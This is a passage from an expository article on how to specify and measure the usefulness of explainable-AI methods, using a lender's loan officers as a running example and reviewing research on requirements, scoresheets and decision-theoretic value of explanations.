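After the classification, experts pick a few end goals, preferably from a concrete scenario, and draw a graph of what these goals depend on. An arrow from A to B means A must hold before anyone can meaningfully pursue B. For the lender, one chain might start with faithful explanations, lead to officers understanding them, and end with officers correcting the model's errors.

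The experts then check each desideratum in the graph against four criteria:

1. Does it have a clear definition?
2. Has anyone expressed it in formal terms, such as a formula?
3. Can existing computational methods achieve it?
4. Are there clear measures of whether, and how far, a system satisfies it?

A desideratum that meets all four is "operationalizable". One that needs something new, such as a different kind of explanation method or an institutional process, is "mechanism-dependent". A "downstream" desideratum is a higher-level aim that may be unachievable until the mechanisms it depends on exist. Zhang and colleagues add that a low rating does not make a desideratum invalid. In the last step, the experts turn the gaps they found into tasks and assign them to the disciplines best placed to do them.

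### The human-oversight case

Zhang and colleagues work through a case similar to the loan officer's. An organisation deploys an AI system and wants people to reject ill-intentioned inputs and correct the system's errors. The end goals are responsibility and performance. For responsibility, they use conditions from Sterz and colleagues. The overseer must know enough about the situation, be able to change the outcome, have control over her own actions and have intentions that fit her role. A loan officer who can overturn rejections but has thirty seconds for each would probably not know enough about the situation to meet the first condition.

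They derive what the explanations must offer from these conditions, including understandability, fit to the context, actionability and timeliness. They place more basic properties, such as faithfulness and robustness, beneath these. The finished graph has 17 nodes.

They consider several of these measurable already. Researchers can test faithfulness by altering inputs, and the robustness of a model or an explanation method by changing the kind of data it receives. Researchers can also keep explanations simple by limiting the number of elements, monitor a system by detecting anomalies or estimating uncertainty, and assess actionability with interventions defined in advance.

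Two other properties have definitions and measures but lack good methods. "Distinction" means showing the reasoning behind a result in a way that helps identify the source of discrimination. "Chronology" means preferring to cite the more recent causes of an event, and Zhang and colleagues think it requires a causal structure that most current methods lack. Security and safety are well defined for systems in general, but researchers have hardly explored what explanations contribute to them.

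Effectiveness, contextualization and understandability are the least clearly defined goals. The literature discusses all three widely, but without precise definitions it is unclear how to achieve or measure them. The paper's glossary entry for effectiveness, for example, amounts to increasing a system's effectiveness and working effectively with it.

The properties with accepted tests mostly concern the model and the method, while the undefined ones concern whether an explanation helps the overseer. A team that measured only the properties with accepted tests might never find out whether its officers catch more errors. Even faithfulness is less measurable than its accepted tests suggest, because two standard tests ranked the same pairs of factors in opposite orders in the four-factor example.

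The graph is open to dispute. Zhang and colleagues make the robustness of the AI system depend on the robustness of the explanation method, but the lender's model could give steady scores even if every explanation were erratic. The arrow makes sense only if it concerns what an overseer can find out about the model, and the graph's single arrow style does not distinguish that from a technical precondition. The oversight graph also puts explanation-related desiderata at the bottom, whereas in the general instructions they presuppose system-related ones.

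Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the classification and the graphs rest on expert judgement, that other experts could reasonably produce different ones, and that nobody has yet validated the framework on a large scale. The same limits apply to a second case, on legal audits.

A further difficulty is that the six "sub-tasks" in the oversight case are research programmes for the people who build explanations. They include developing explanation methods that incorporate causal structure, reconciling methods that serve different desiderata, and defining measurable criteria for effectiveness and context. Some could take years. An evaluation needs tasks that the people who read explanations, such as loan officers, can pass or fail.

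The word "task" is similarly confusing in *Requirements Modeling and Elicitation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence Based on i\** (2024), by Navarro, Lavalle and colleagues, where it means a form of explanation, such as text, visualisation or examples. The paper presents a diagram language that connects stakeholders, explanation goals, tasks and indicators of quality. It applies the language to a neurologist who uses an AI system to diagnose ADHD, but the resulting interface is a design for ideal conditions, and the paper does not report a test of whether it helps the neurologist.

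The dependency graph is more useful for diagnosing a failure than for defining success. If officers with explanations catch no more errors than officers without them, the lender can check whether the explanations were faithful before it pays for a new screen design. But the lender can only recognize this as a failure if it has already written down what officers were supposed to achieve.

### Writing the requirement down

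Requirements engineering is the part of software engineering that covers finding out what a system must do, specifying it and checking the specification with the people concerned. The field began to consider explanations around 2019, when Köhl and colleagues proposed a template for explainability requirements. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) quotes the template, which has slots for the system, the target group, the context, what must be explained and which aspect of it matters. For the lender, the completed template might read: "The scoring system must be explainable to loan officers, during the review of a rejection, with respect to the reasons for the applicant's score."

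This improves on "the system must be explainable", but it still needs a separate definition of "explainable". *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (2019) defines a system as explainable to a group if something or someone can produce a suitable explanation for that group. The explanation can come from a human expert, but one that exists only in theory doesn't count. Köhl and colleagues require an explanation to make any representative of the group understand the matter.

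*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares four such definitions and combines them, defining an explanation as information that contributes to a representative's understanding, in a given context and with a given goal. "Contributes to" is realistic, since explaining something often takes several exchanges, but almost any true sentence about the model would qualify. Including a goal is more promising, depending on which goal is chosen. For their running example, a smart coffee machine, Leue and colleagues suggest goals that include consumer trust and shorter production delays, the second of which can be tested with a stopwatch.

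*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* stresses that the purpose of the AI system also has to be clear first. If the lender introduced officer reviews to catch wrongful refusals, a good explanation helps officers find them. If it introduced the reviews to clear a backlog, speed matters more, and the same explanation might count as a failure.

Practitioners have trouble with this step even when they know the product well. Habiba, Mauser and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability*, asked eight practitioners at Daimler Truck to think aloud while they gathered, specified and validated explanation requirements for a driver-assistance feature. The practitioners tried three established techniques at each stage. They could not agree on what an explanation was, and when brainstorming they drifted towards familiar topics such as performance and safety.

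The confusion carried over into later stages. Participants who wrote requirements in structured language did not know how to make them measurable, and those who drew use-case diagrams left out acceptance criteria. During validation, many discussions focused on whether the wording was clear instead of whether the explanations would help users understand or decide. These findings are preliminary and come from one company, but the last mistake is easy to make because a reviewer can judge wording without involving users.

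### Ten properties of a well-written requirement

Obaidi and colleagues focus on how explanation requirements are worded. They screened 70 papers and derived 24 candidate properties of a good requirement from eight of them and interviews with three developers. After removing three that overlapped with others or concerned documentation, they asked 20 people with practical experience of requirements to rate the rest and pick the five most and five least important. The resulting guideline has ten properties, most of which concern language. A requirement should be unambiguous, clear, understandable, readable, objective and consistent in its terms. It should also follow a set structure and contain only one demand.

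The remaining two, completeness and verifiability, matter most for testing. A complete requirement must state the actor, the trigger, the system's behaviour and the expected outcome. A verifiable requirement must give measurable criteria, such as times, counts or percentages, and avoid words like "user-friendly".

Obaidi and colleagues built these rules into a tool in which the language model GPT-4o-mini drafts a requirement, scores it on each property and suggests revisions. Six practitioners each wrote three requirements by hand and then three with the tool. The average time fell by 23.5%, from 1 minute 51 seconds to 1 minute 25 seconds. Some of this reduction may come from practice, because everyone worked by hand first. The effect was only just significant in the main analysis (p = 0.049).

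In a second study, 18 software developers compared the handwritten and tool-supported versions. They found no significant difference in how well the requirements were written or how much they would help with implementation. Because the practitioners had the guideline in both conditions, the two studies test the tool and not the ten properties. They leave open whether requirements that follow the guideline are better than those written without it.

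The tool also allowed some untestable requirements. One required explanations in a mathematics app to make its interface easier to understand, and suggested tooltips, an introduction for new users, clear error messages and reasons for requesting permissions. It did not specify which parts of the interface confused people, when the explanations should appear or how to tell whether they had worked. Developers rated it lowest for implementability among the tool-supported requirements, yet its median rating was still +1 on a scale from −3 to +3. Developers can apparently find a requirement somewhat helpful even when nobody could verify it.

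Correctness is missing from the ten, although it was among the properties that survey participants most often put in their top five. Obaidi and colleagues left it out because judging whether a requirement matches what the stakeholder needs takes knowledge of the person and the situation, which the text alone doesn't provide.

This omission is reasonable in a writing guide, but it limits what the guide can achieve. For example, a lender might write this requirement: "When a loan officer opens a rejected application, the system displays the three factors with the largest SHAP values within two seconds, and the officer can read them without scrolling." It names an actor, a trigger, a behaviour and an outcome, and a tester could check it in a minute. But the lender could meet it while its officers went on upholding wrongful refusals, because the expected outcome describes the screen and none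 of the ten properties requires the writer to describe the officer's decision instead.

Obaidi and colleagues allow that an explanation need may be met by changing the system, as well as by an explanation in the app or a direct reply to the user. This option is useful, but explanation researchers tend to neglect it. If officers keep asking why the model treats 24 months of credit history so differently from 23, the lender might do better to smooth out the jump than to explain it.

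### A scoresheet instead of a sentence

Another option is to specify explanations with a standard form. Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025) developed one in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* because they found existing standards too general. The form records whether there is access to the source code, the training data, the developers and trusted experts in the field. It also covers how reliably explanations reflect the system's actual reasoning, what steps the developers took to ensure this, and whether there is information on how the system as a whole works and how well it does so.

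The longest part concerns explanations of single outputs. The person filling in the form notes whether explanations are interactive, can be adapted to the reader, and indicate how confident the system is and how far they generalise. She also ticks the kinds of question the system can answer, including "why?", "why not?", "what if?", "how to be?" (what would have to change to get another outcome) and "how to still be?" (what could change without altering the outcome). The rejected applicant would mostly care about "how to be?", while an applicant who has just been approved and is thinking of opening another credit card would want "how to still be?".

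Winikoff and colleagues filled in the form for six systems, from a taxi scheduler to ChatGPT recommending activities for tourists. ChatGPT did better than they had expected on the range of questions it could answer. But the form also covers measures to ensure that a system's explanations match its real reasons. They found no information on any such measures for ChatGPT, so they concluded that nobody could rely on its explanations.

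Winikoff and colleagues suggest that a bank could use the scoresheet to specify what a planned loan system must offer. It would work well for excluding products. If applicants must be able to ask "how to be?", the bank can reject any system without that box ticked. But a tick records that a feature exists and doesn't show whether applicants who use it choose a change that gets them approved. Some boxes also require users to make their own judgement, such as whether a description of the system is "adequate". The researchers therefore tell users to identify the stakeholders, their goals and the acceptable level of risk before they begin, so the lender still has to turn goals into requirements itself. So far, only Winikoff and two colleagues have used the scoresheet.

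### Rewriting "loan officers need transparent explanations"

Usability engineers also had to turn a goal, "easy to use", into requirements they could test. *Common Industry Specification for Usability* (Theofanos, 2007) describes a standard that requires three kinds of information: the context of use, including users, goals and tasks; criteria for performance and satisfaction; and the method for testing whether the product meets them. Moshkovitz and colleagues similarly want every evaluation in explainability research to specify its task, stakeholders, success criteria and trade-offs.

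Suppose the lender's managers say that loan officers need transparent explanations and, when questioned further, explain that they are worried about refusals caused by mistakes in applicants' files. In Suresh and colleagues' terms, the objective is to decide what to do with the model's output, and the task is to assess the reliability of one prediction. The table sets this out in six parts. Its numbers are invented, and a real lender would have to justify its own.

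| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Person | Loan officers who already review rejections for this lender |
| Situation | An applicant has disputed a rejection; the officer has the score, the credit file, the applicant's documents and ten minutes |
| Task | Overturn the rejection if it results from a wrong entry in the file, and otherwise uphold it |
| Comparison | Officers assigned at random to do the same work without the explanation |
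| Measure | The share of error-based rejections overturned, and the share of sound rejections overturned |
| Threshold | At least 20 percentage points more of the first, and at most 2 points more of the second |

The task needs a right answer that the experimenter knows. Repayment can't be the standard, because the lender never finds out whether the people it rejected would have repaid. Errors in files are easier to establish. The lender can take old disputes that it has since investigated, and count a rejection as error-based if correcting the file brings the score below the rejection threshold. This covers only one reason for overturning a rejection. If officers should also consider circumstances that the model ignores, that needs a separate requirement.

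The comparison group must see the model's score. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) shows how to arrange this in an experiment on loan approval. Some participants decided without AI, some saw the AI's prediction with its confidence and accuracy, and the rest saw all of that plus one of four types of explanation. Comparing the groups that saw explanations with the participants who had no AI would mix the effect of the explanation with that of the prediction.

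Both measures are necessary because an explanation that made officers doubt every score would lead them to overturn more of the rejections based on errors, but also many sound ones. Under Obaidi and colleagues' rule that a requirement should contain only one demand, the two limits would be separate requirements, which does no harm as long as an explanation has to meet both.

Sensible thresholds depend on what share of the reviewed rejections are errors. Suppose officers review 400 disputed rejections a month, of which 100 are errors. With an explanation that just meets the requirement, officers correct 20 more errors but also overturn 6 more sound rejections. Now suppose the lender uses the same explanation for all 1,000 rejections a month, of which 50 are errors. If the percentages stay the same, officers correct 10 more errors but overturn 19 more sound rejections. An explanation can therefore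 meet thresholds that are sensible for disputes and still do more harm than good when used for all rejections, at least if the lender considers both mistakes equally serious.

Testing the requirement also costs money. If officers without the explanation overturn 5% of sound rejections, the test needs about 1,500 decisions on sound rejections in each group to rule out a rise of more than 2 percentage points. This assumes the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of ruling out that rise if the explanation does no harm. At ten minutes per decision, the two groups together need 500 hours of work. The error-based cases would add to that total, as would allowing for one officer's decisions tending to resemble each other. A small lender may have to accept a wider margin, and should then write it into the requirement.

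The requirement reads: "Loan officers have ten minutes to review a disputed rejection. Compared with officers who see the same material without the explanation, those who see it must overturn at least 20 percentage points more of the rejections caused by file errors, and at most 2 percentage points more of the other rejections." The requirement does not specify SHAP or transparency, so the developer may try any method, though a two-reason notice that omits the mistyped figure would probably fail.

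The applicant's legal right to an accurate notice does not fit into this requirement and needs a separate one. The duty to give that notice has a different justification, in Zhang and colleagues' terms, so the lender can't make up for an inaccurate notice with better decisions by its officers.

The new wording also doesn't show whether the requirement is correct in Obaidi and colleagues' sense. The managers said that officers struggle with errors in files, but they were describing other people's work. If a week of watching reviews showed that officers find the errors easily and spend most of their time writing replies to angry applicants, the requirement would still be testable, but it would address the wrong task.

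## Measuring whether an explanation helped someone reach a goal

The lender's requirement compares officers who see an explanation with officers who don't. If the first group does no better, the result alone doesn't show why. The explanation may have been wrong, the officers may have misread it, or they may have understood it but had no time to act. *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021) separates these possibilities with a causal chain. An explanation method provides information, the information improves someone's understanding of the system, and that understanding helps satisfy an interest, such as correcting an error or knowing whether the system is fair.

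Context affects the last two links. People under time pressure may understand less from the same information. How much a person needs to understand depends on the stakes and on whether the outcome was good or bad for her. Langer and colleagues cite a study by Kizilcec in which explanations changed people's views of a system's fairness only when the outcome had violated their expectations. If the lender tested its notices on approved applicants, it might find no effect and wrongly conclude that the notices would not affect refused applicants either.

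Langer and colleagues distinguish two ways an interest can be satisfied, "epistemic" and "substantial". A wish for fairness is epistemically satisfied when the person can tell whether the system is fair, and substantially satisfied when the system is fair. Explanations can always contribute to epistemic satisfaction, but they often contribute to substantial satisfaction only indirectly, as when an explanation reveals that the model penalises women and the developer then corrects it.

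An explanation can lower people's trust in a model even as it helps them judge when to trust it. For example, a loan officer who learns that the model often errs on short credit histories can better judge when to rely on it, but may trust it less overall. A survey that counted higher trust as success would record this as a failure.

### Which link a test measures

In *A New Perspective on Evaluation Methods for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Speith and Langer (2023) propose sorting evaluation methods by the part of the chain they measure.

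| What the test measures | Examples | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Faithfulness tests; ratings of how satisfying or detailed an explanation is | Readers may learn nothing from accurate or satisfying information |
| Understanding | Size of a surrogate model; people's reports of their own understanding; questions about the system | People may overrate their understanding, and some large models are easier to follow than smaller ones |
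| Satisfied interest | Trust ratings; speed and accuracy of people working with the system | Why the explanation succeeded or failed |

This scheme classifies studies differently from Doshi-Velez and Kim's three levels, which depend on who takes part and how realistic the task is. A study that recruits real loan officers but only asks them to rate the explanations still measures only the information. When Speith and Langer sorted methods from an earlier review, they found none that measured whether interests were satisfied without human participants.

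Measuring all three helps to locate a failure. Suppose officers miss the lender's target but correctly answer questions about how the model reached its scores. Their understanding of the model is then not the problem. They may, for example, lack access to the records they need to confirm an error. Langer and colleagues conclude that no explanation method can fix a problem of that kind. If the officers answer wrongly, the lender should check whether the explanation was accurate and whether its format suited them.

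A success also needs scrutiny, because what the explanation said may not have caused it. Officers might make better decisions only because an extra screen slows them down, or trust the model more because any explanation makes a score look justified. Langer and colleagues think explanations work by helping people understand, but Speith and Langer note that studies of outcomes such as trust rarely test this.

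### The best score anyone could reach

Suppose officers who see the explanation decide correctly 3 percentage points more often. That could be nearly all the improvement possible or a small part of it. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) uses decision theory to work out how much improvement was possible. It treats a use of explanations as a decision problem with five parts. The table gives the paper's main medical example and a version for the lender.

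| Part | Meaning | Doctor | Loan officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | The fact that the person does not know | Disease present or absent | Rejection mistaken or sound |
| Actions | What the person can do | Order a biopsy or not | Overturn or uphold |
| Utility | The score for each action in each state | Biopsy: 1 if the disease is present, 0 if absent; no biopsy: 0.5 | 1 if right, 0 if wrong |
| Prior | The probability of each state before seeing the case | Share of patients with the disease | 20% of rejections mistaken |
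| Signals | What the person sees before acting | Radiograph, model's prediction, explanation | File, score, explanation |

Guo and colleagues then imagine an ideal agent who knows how often each signal occurs with each state. The agent uses Bayes' rule to update the prior and picks the action with the highest expected utility. Without any signals, it must choose one action for every case, and its score is the baseline:

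R(∅) = maxₐ E[u(a, s)]

Here u(a, s) is the utility of action a in state s. With signals V, it can choose the best action for each value v it observes, and its average score is the benchmark:

R(V) = Eᵥ[maxₐ E[u(a, s) | V = v]]

No one with only the same signals can do better on average. If X is all the features of a case, the most anyone can gain from them is R(X) − R(∅), which Guo and colleagues call the theoretic value of explanation.

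In the lender's case, a rejection is again mistaken if correcting the file would reverse it. Since 20% of rejections are mistaken, an officer who always upholds them scores 0.80. Suppose 15% of rejected files contain a marker, such as a utilisation figure that contradicts the applicant's card statement, and 90% of the rejections with the marker are mistaken. Of every 100 rejections, the 15 with the marker include, on average, 13.5 mistaken and 1.5 sound. The other 85 include 6.5 mistaken and 78.5 sound. An officer who overturns only the marked rejections is right in 13.5 + 78.5 = 92 cases and scores 0.92. If the file contains no other useful clue, 0.92 is the benchmark, and an officer can gain at most 0.12 over always upholding rejections.

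The lender can calculate this before recruiting officers for a study. If the marker appeared in only 2% of files and was just as reliable, the most anyone could gain would be 0.016, so even a perfect explanation would hardly change the results. This maximum is the same for every explanation method. Guo and colleagues consider that an advantage, because the first step is to find a problem where telling cases apart matters.

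Their medical example happens to give the same number. Because the utility of no biopsy is 0.5, the doctor should order a biopsy when the probability of disease is above 0.5. They estimated a potential gain of about 0.12 using hospital records and chest radiographs, with heart dysfunction as the disease and blood tests to determine who had it. The gain was roughly a quarter of the baseline, which suggested that explanations had room to help.

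To make that estimate, Guo and colleagues grouped similar cases. Every radiograph is different, so without grouping, an agent that had memorised the diagnosis for each image would appear perfect. They accepted only groupings that worked about as well on cases held back for testing. Grouping discards detail, so a radiologist who sees the full image could in principle beat the benchmark. The 0.12 is therefore an estimate for the grouped data, not a firm limit on what doctors can achieve.

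### Why an ideal reasoner needs no explanation

Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation computed from the features and the model's prediction adds nothing to the ideal agent's score. Writing ŷ for the prediction and z for the explanation, the result is R(X, ŷ, z) = R(X, ŷ). The proof uses a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. If someone who has signal A can produce signal B from it without learning anything more about the state, then A is worth at least as much as B in every decision problem. The argument has three steps:

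1. Anyone who has the features and the prediction can compute the explanation, so the two are worth at least as much as all three together.
2. Anyone who has all three can ignore the explanation, so the three are worth at least as much as the two.
3. The two sets of signals are therefore worth the same.

Likewise, the prediction adds no information for an agent who sees all of the model's inputs, because the model computes it from those inputs. For this agent, R(X, ŷ) = R(X).

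An attribution of +2 to utilisation, for example, is calculated from the applicant's file. An ideal officer would already know how often files like this one lead to mistaken rejections, but a real officer doesn't, and can't weigh every entry in ten minutes. Anyone who expects an explanation to help therefore assumes that people fail to use some of the information in front of them.

Guo and colleagues describe how explanations might help three kinds of imperfect reasoner. "Misinformed" agents see only a blurred version of the features. Explanations help them if it is easier to learn how explanations relate to the truth than how the raw features do. An officer may soon notice that rejections based mainly on utilisation deserve a second look. "Misoptimizing" agents have accurate beliefs but choose actions imprecisely, perhaps for lack of time, and an explanation can help them judge when the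 prediction is likely to be right. "Uninformed" agents don't know how features or predictions relate to the truth. They need an explanation that directly conveys something about the truth, such as the probability that the prediction is correct, so feature attributions would be little use to an officer with no experience of credit files.

The result depends on what information the reader already has. A refused applicant may not know what the lender has on file, so a notice that reports her utilisation as 95% could give even an ideal applicant new information. For an auditor, the unknown state may instead be a fact about the model. Two models can give the same output for the same input through different internal steps, and an explanation that shows those steps may add information. Guo and colleagues apply their framework to a simulated audit of a model's training, but their proof assumes that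 the input and the prediction fully determine the explanation.

### How much of the potential an officer gains

The theoretic value is the improvement an explanation makes possible. To measure the improvement it achieved, which Guo and colleagues call its behavioural value, the lender randomly assigns officers to work with or without the explanation, then subtracts the average score without it from the average score with it. If officers average 0.82 without the explanation and 0.85 with it, the behavioural value is 0.03, a quarter of the potential 0.12. But officers had only 0.10 left to gain, so the explanation delivered 30% of the improvement still available to them.

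Guo and colleagues define the remaining potential more carefully, as the human-complementary value R(X) − R(Aᴴ), where Aᴴ is the officer's unaided decisions. R(Aᴴ) is the score of an ideal agent who sees only those decisions, so it can differ from the officer's own score. In this example both scores are 0.82, because an officer can beat 0.80 only if most of the rejections she overturns are mistaken, so the ideal agent would copy her.

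The difference matters for a weaker officer. If she overturns all 15 marked rejections and 22 sound ones, she scores 0.70, which is 0.22 below the benchmark. Only 13.5 of the 37 rejections she overturned were mistaken, so an ideal agent shown her decisions would ignore them, uphold every rejection and score 0.80. The human-complementary value is therefore 0.12. She could gain the other 0.10 by learning that most rejections are sound and upholding them all.

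If an explanation raised this officer's score to 0.83, her gain of 0.13 would exceed the theoretic value. Guo and colleagues take such a result as a sign that the task was badly designed, because much of the improvement might have come from telling participants the prior.

One can also calculate the value of an explanation without the file as R(Z) − R(∅), where Z is the explanation alone. This value can be a poor guide to usefulness. Suppose the explanation names utilisation as a main reason in 40 of every 100 rejections, including all 15 with the marker. About 15 of the 40 are mistaken. An ideal agent who saw only the explanation would still uphold all 40, so the explanation alone has no value. Yet it could help a hurried officer a great deal, because she would know from it which figure to compare with the card statement. In the radiograph example, explanations that showed a similar patient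 had more value on their own than LIME or SHAP, but all had far less value than the features. Guo and colleagues caution that this ranking may not match how well the methods work in practice.

All these figures are based on the assumption that the officer has no private information, meaning nothing relevant beyond the file. If she phones applicants, she may score above 0.92. To test the assumption, the lender can give an ideal agent both the file and her unaided decisions, and see whether it scores higher than with the file alone. For example, she might overturn five of the 85 unmarked rejections and be right about four. If the agent followed her on those five, its score would rise from 0.92 to 0.95, which would become the new benchmark. Even this may be too low, since her decisions reflect only part of what she knows.

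### Measures for five purposes

Correct decisions on individual cases are only one possible goal. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) defines a measure for each of five purposes. In its formulas, H is a person, AI is the system, ξ is the explanation and φ is a score chosen for the purpose. A plus sign marks the state of the person, the system or the team after the person has used the explanation. E is the average over the people and systems of interest.

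| Purpose | Measure M(ξ) | A version for the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Model improvement | E[φ(AI⁺)] | Accuracy of the model after the developer has revised it |
| Teaching | E[φ(H⁺)] | Trainee officers' accuracy on new files, without the explanation |
| Reliance | E[φ(HAI⁺)] | Accuracy of the decisions that officers make with the model's help |
| Recommended actions | E[Follows × Benefit] | What applicants gain by following the advice they receive |
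| Engagement | E[Engagement] | How often applicants open the lender's app |

Reliance is scored by how well the person and the system perform together. An officer who agreed with the model more often would improve their joint performance only if the model was right in those cases.

Multiplying the share of applicants who follow a recommended action by the average gain from following it can give the wrong average benefit. Suppose half of all applicants would gain £1,000 by following the advice, the other half would gain nothing, and half of all applicants follow it. The average benefit is £500 per applicant if the followers are the people who stand to gain, and zero if they are the others. Multiplying the averages gives £250 in both cases, so the lender has to record whether each person followed the advice and how much they stood to gain from it.

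Kenny and colleagues say that these scores are meaningful only when compared with alternatives, which should include a control group given no explanation. They illustrate the teaching measure with an experiment by Warren and colleagues in which people learned to make predictions about blood alcohol. On new cases, people who had seen counterfactual explanations were right 63.6% of the time, and people who had seen causal explanations were right 61.4% of the time. The control group was right 59.0% of the time, so the gains from the explanations were only 4.6 and 2.4 percentage points.

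Some applicants in the control group would pay down their cards even though they receive no recommended actions. The lender should therefore decide in advance which actions count and record them in both groups. Otherwise, it will attribute to the explanation actions that people would have taken anyway.

Kenny and colleagues care more about how explanations rank than about their raw scores, partly because their paper tests language models as stand-ins for human participants. A ranking is enough to choose between two explanations that require the same resources, but it doesn't show whether the better one justifies using more. An explanation that raises officers' scores from 0.82 to 0.85 ranks above no explanation, but so would one that raised them only to 0.821.

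An explanation can also score well for serving the wrong person. Kenny and colleagues allow "benefit" to include other stakeholders' gains, such as the interest a bank earns on a loan. A lender that counted this interest as a benefit could give a high score to advice that led applicants to borrow more than they could afford.

Engagement is even easier to misuse. Kenny and colleagues define it mainly for systems that recommend entertainment or educational content. Their example is a study by Herlocker and colleagues in which participants saw explanations for film recommendations and rated how likely they were to see a film. An explanation could score well by persuading people to see films they would dislike. Similarly, if the lender explained its loan offers with "people like you chose this loan", more applicants might open the offers without making better choices. The lender should therefore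 specify whose goal a measure represents before choosing it, and check separately that success for one party doesn't harm another.

### Goals without a checkable answer

Guo and colleagues say their framework fits any use of explanations where one can define a true state and the decision maker is uncertain about it. Some reasons for giving explanations don't seem to meet these conditions.

One goal of an explanation is to show respect for the person. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) points out that reasons give people grounds for detailed criticism. This may matter even more when no appeal is possible, as with a supreme court's judgment, because people can then only criticize the decision publicly. In the participant study *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), people wanted explanations partly so that they could find errors, appeal or improve their credit scores, but some also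 saw an explanation as a sign of respect. If applicants have a right to respect, better decisions by officers can't make up for a lack of it, just as they can't make up for inaccurate notices.

The practical reasons those participants gave can still be tested. One said that an explanation might show a person that she had no reason to appeal. A lender could therefore measure whether applicants appeal when their files contain errors and accept the decision when their files contain none. Counting appeals alone would miss the benefit of avoiding needless ones.

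Respect has no such score, but the lender can check some minimum conditions for it. A reason that is false or that the applicant can't understand gives her no proper grounds for criticism. The lender can therefore test its notices for faithfulness and comprehension, though the results don't measure dignity. Asking applicants whether they felt respected would be a poor substitute, because a kind letter with invented reasons might get excellent ratings.

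Legitimacy raises a similar problem. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) argues that a state is not legitimate if its citizens cannot tell whether it follows proper procedures or has the right to rule, even if it uses its power for good ends. On this view, those who govern owe explanations mainly to the political community, not just to the person affected by a decision. Citizens cannot govern themselves as equals if power operates in secret, even when secrecy would lead to equally good outcomes. The argument is a better fit for a public welfare agency than for one lender among many.

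Lazar's standard is close to a task that researchers could test. It requires that a reasonably competent citizen be able to determine whether the powerful are acting legitimately and with proper authority, and feeling that one understands is not enough. Researchers could show people explanations of several decision systems, some of which break their published rules, and count how often people identify the violations. Lazar also thinks the powerful must be able to explain their decisions when called on, but need not explain every one, so a test could focus on whole systems.

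Such a test works for violations of a written rule. It is harder to score judgements about whether the rule itself is acceptable, because people may disagree about the answer. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, distinguish a description of a model's rules from an explanation of why the rules are what they are. For example, an officer could catch every file error and still not know why the lender treats a credit history under 24 months as a risk. People usually rely on intuition to judge whether the rules described are justified, but models are often valuable because they find patterns that defy intuition. Selbst and Barocas conclude that people also need to know how the model was developed.

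Some people also want to understand a system for its own sake. *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Buchholz, 2022) treats producing an explanation as an "epistemic end", an aim concerning what someone believes or understands. Achieving it may also be a means to something else, such as contesting a decision. In one example, a loan applicant asks why the lender refused her. She also asks how the model works internally because machine learning interests her, and she need not act on the answer.

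Understanding can be measured without a practical payoff, because a person's answers about a system can be right or wrong. Langer and colleagues describe tests in which people explain a system in their own words, draw how they think it works, or predict its output for a given profile. Guo and colleagues extend their own framework to beliefs by having people state a probability instead of choosing an action. They score that probability with a "proper scoring rule", under which people can't expect to score higher by misreporting what they believe. These measures cover only the questions the researcher thought to ask.

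When the goal is respect or legitimacy, a test can show whether an explanation meets a condition, but the reason for giving the explanation does not depend on improving anyone's score. A poor result on the loan officers' task therefore does not justify withholding reasons from applicants. The applicants' right to reasons also does not show that the same explanation helps officers.

### When people disagree about what counts as better

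The score of 1 or 0 treats upholding a mistaken rejection and overturning a sound one as equally bad, but applicants and shareholders may each consider one error worse than the other. Guo and colleagues suggest calculating the value of information for a class of utility functions. With two states and two actions, each function can be reduced to a threshold probability of a mistake, above which an officer should overturn the rejection. If one signal is worth at least as much as another at every threshold, it is worth at least as much for any utility function.

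In the lender's example, 90% of marked rejections are mistaken, compared with about 8% of unmarked ones, so overturning only the marked ones is the best policy for any threshold between those figures. It remains the best policy if overturning a sound rejection is anywhere from a twelfth to nine times as bad as upholding a mistaken one, although the size of the gain changes.

Guo and colleagues propose the smallest value over all thresholds from 0 to 1 as a summary. Taken literally, this is always zero, because at a threshold of 0 the officer loses nothing by overturning every rejection, so no information can help her. The lender has to limit the range to trade-offs that someone might reasonably accept, which requires a value judgement outside the calculation.

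Applicants' own goals are harder to handle because applicants differ in what they can do and how they weigh the results. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) describes an "autonomy paradox". A lender that wants to respect an applicant's autonomy has to guess which information she will find valuable. It could guess better if it knew more about her life, but collecting those details would intrude on her privacy, which is also part of her autonomy. The paper acknowledges that a better-informed explanation may still increase her autonomy on balance.

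A study can ask volunteers what they want to do and report results separately for each goal. The same notice might help people who want to dispute an error but not people who want to qualify next year. A single average would hide this difference, and it would change with the mix of volunteers even if the notice stayed the same.

### Exploring before fixing a goal

Another objection is that it is too early for this work. Moshkovitz and colleagues, who want explainability research to put foundations first, discuss three versions of it. The first is that current methods may be too flawed to build foundations on, so researchers might do better to discard them and try new ones. The second is that new methods can yield useful insights quickly, while foundational work may take years. The third is that working methods came before theory in deep learning, and explainability might develop the same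 way.

They reply to the first point that foundations include goals and ways of evaluating future methods, and need not be theorems about existing ones. To the second, they say that working on principles early can save researchers years of work in unpromising directions. They also reject the comparison with deep learning. Deep learning methods lacked theory, but researchers could see predictive performance improve. Explainability has no comparably clear sign of progress, so more methods may only add to the confusion.

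Their surveys give some support to this reply. Of the 617 papers they reviewed, 77% proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what explanations should achieve. About three quarters of the 34 researchers and practitioners they asked said that explanations had helped moderately or significantly in a recent project. These benefits may be real, but few respondents could show it. Only 12% had run a user study, and 44% said that not knowing how to check the quality of explanations was a challenge.

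The case for fixed goals is weaker when nobody has yet claimed that a method is useful. Moshkovitz and colleagues do not call for a pause in developing methods, and they exempt research on model internals that aims mainly at scientific understanding. Buchholz argues that people must specify a method's purpose in enough detail before they can judge whether it is suitable. Under this requirement, they can still invent a method without a purpose in mind.

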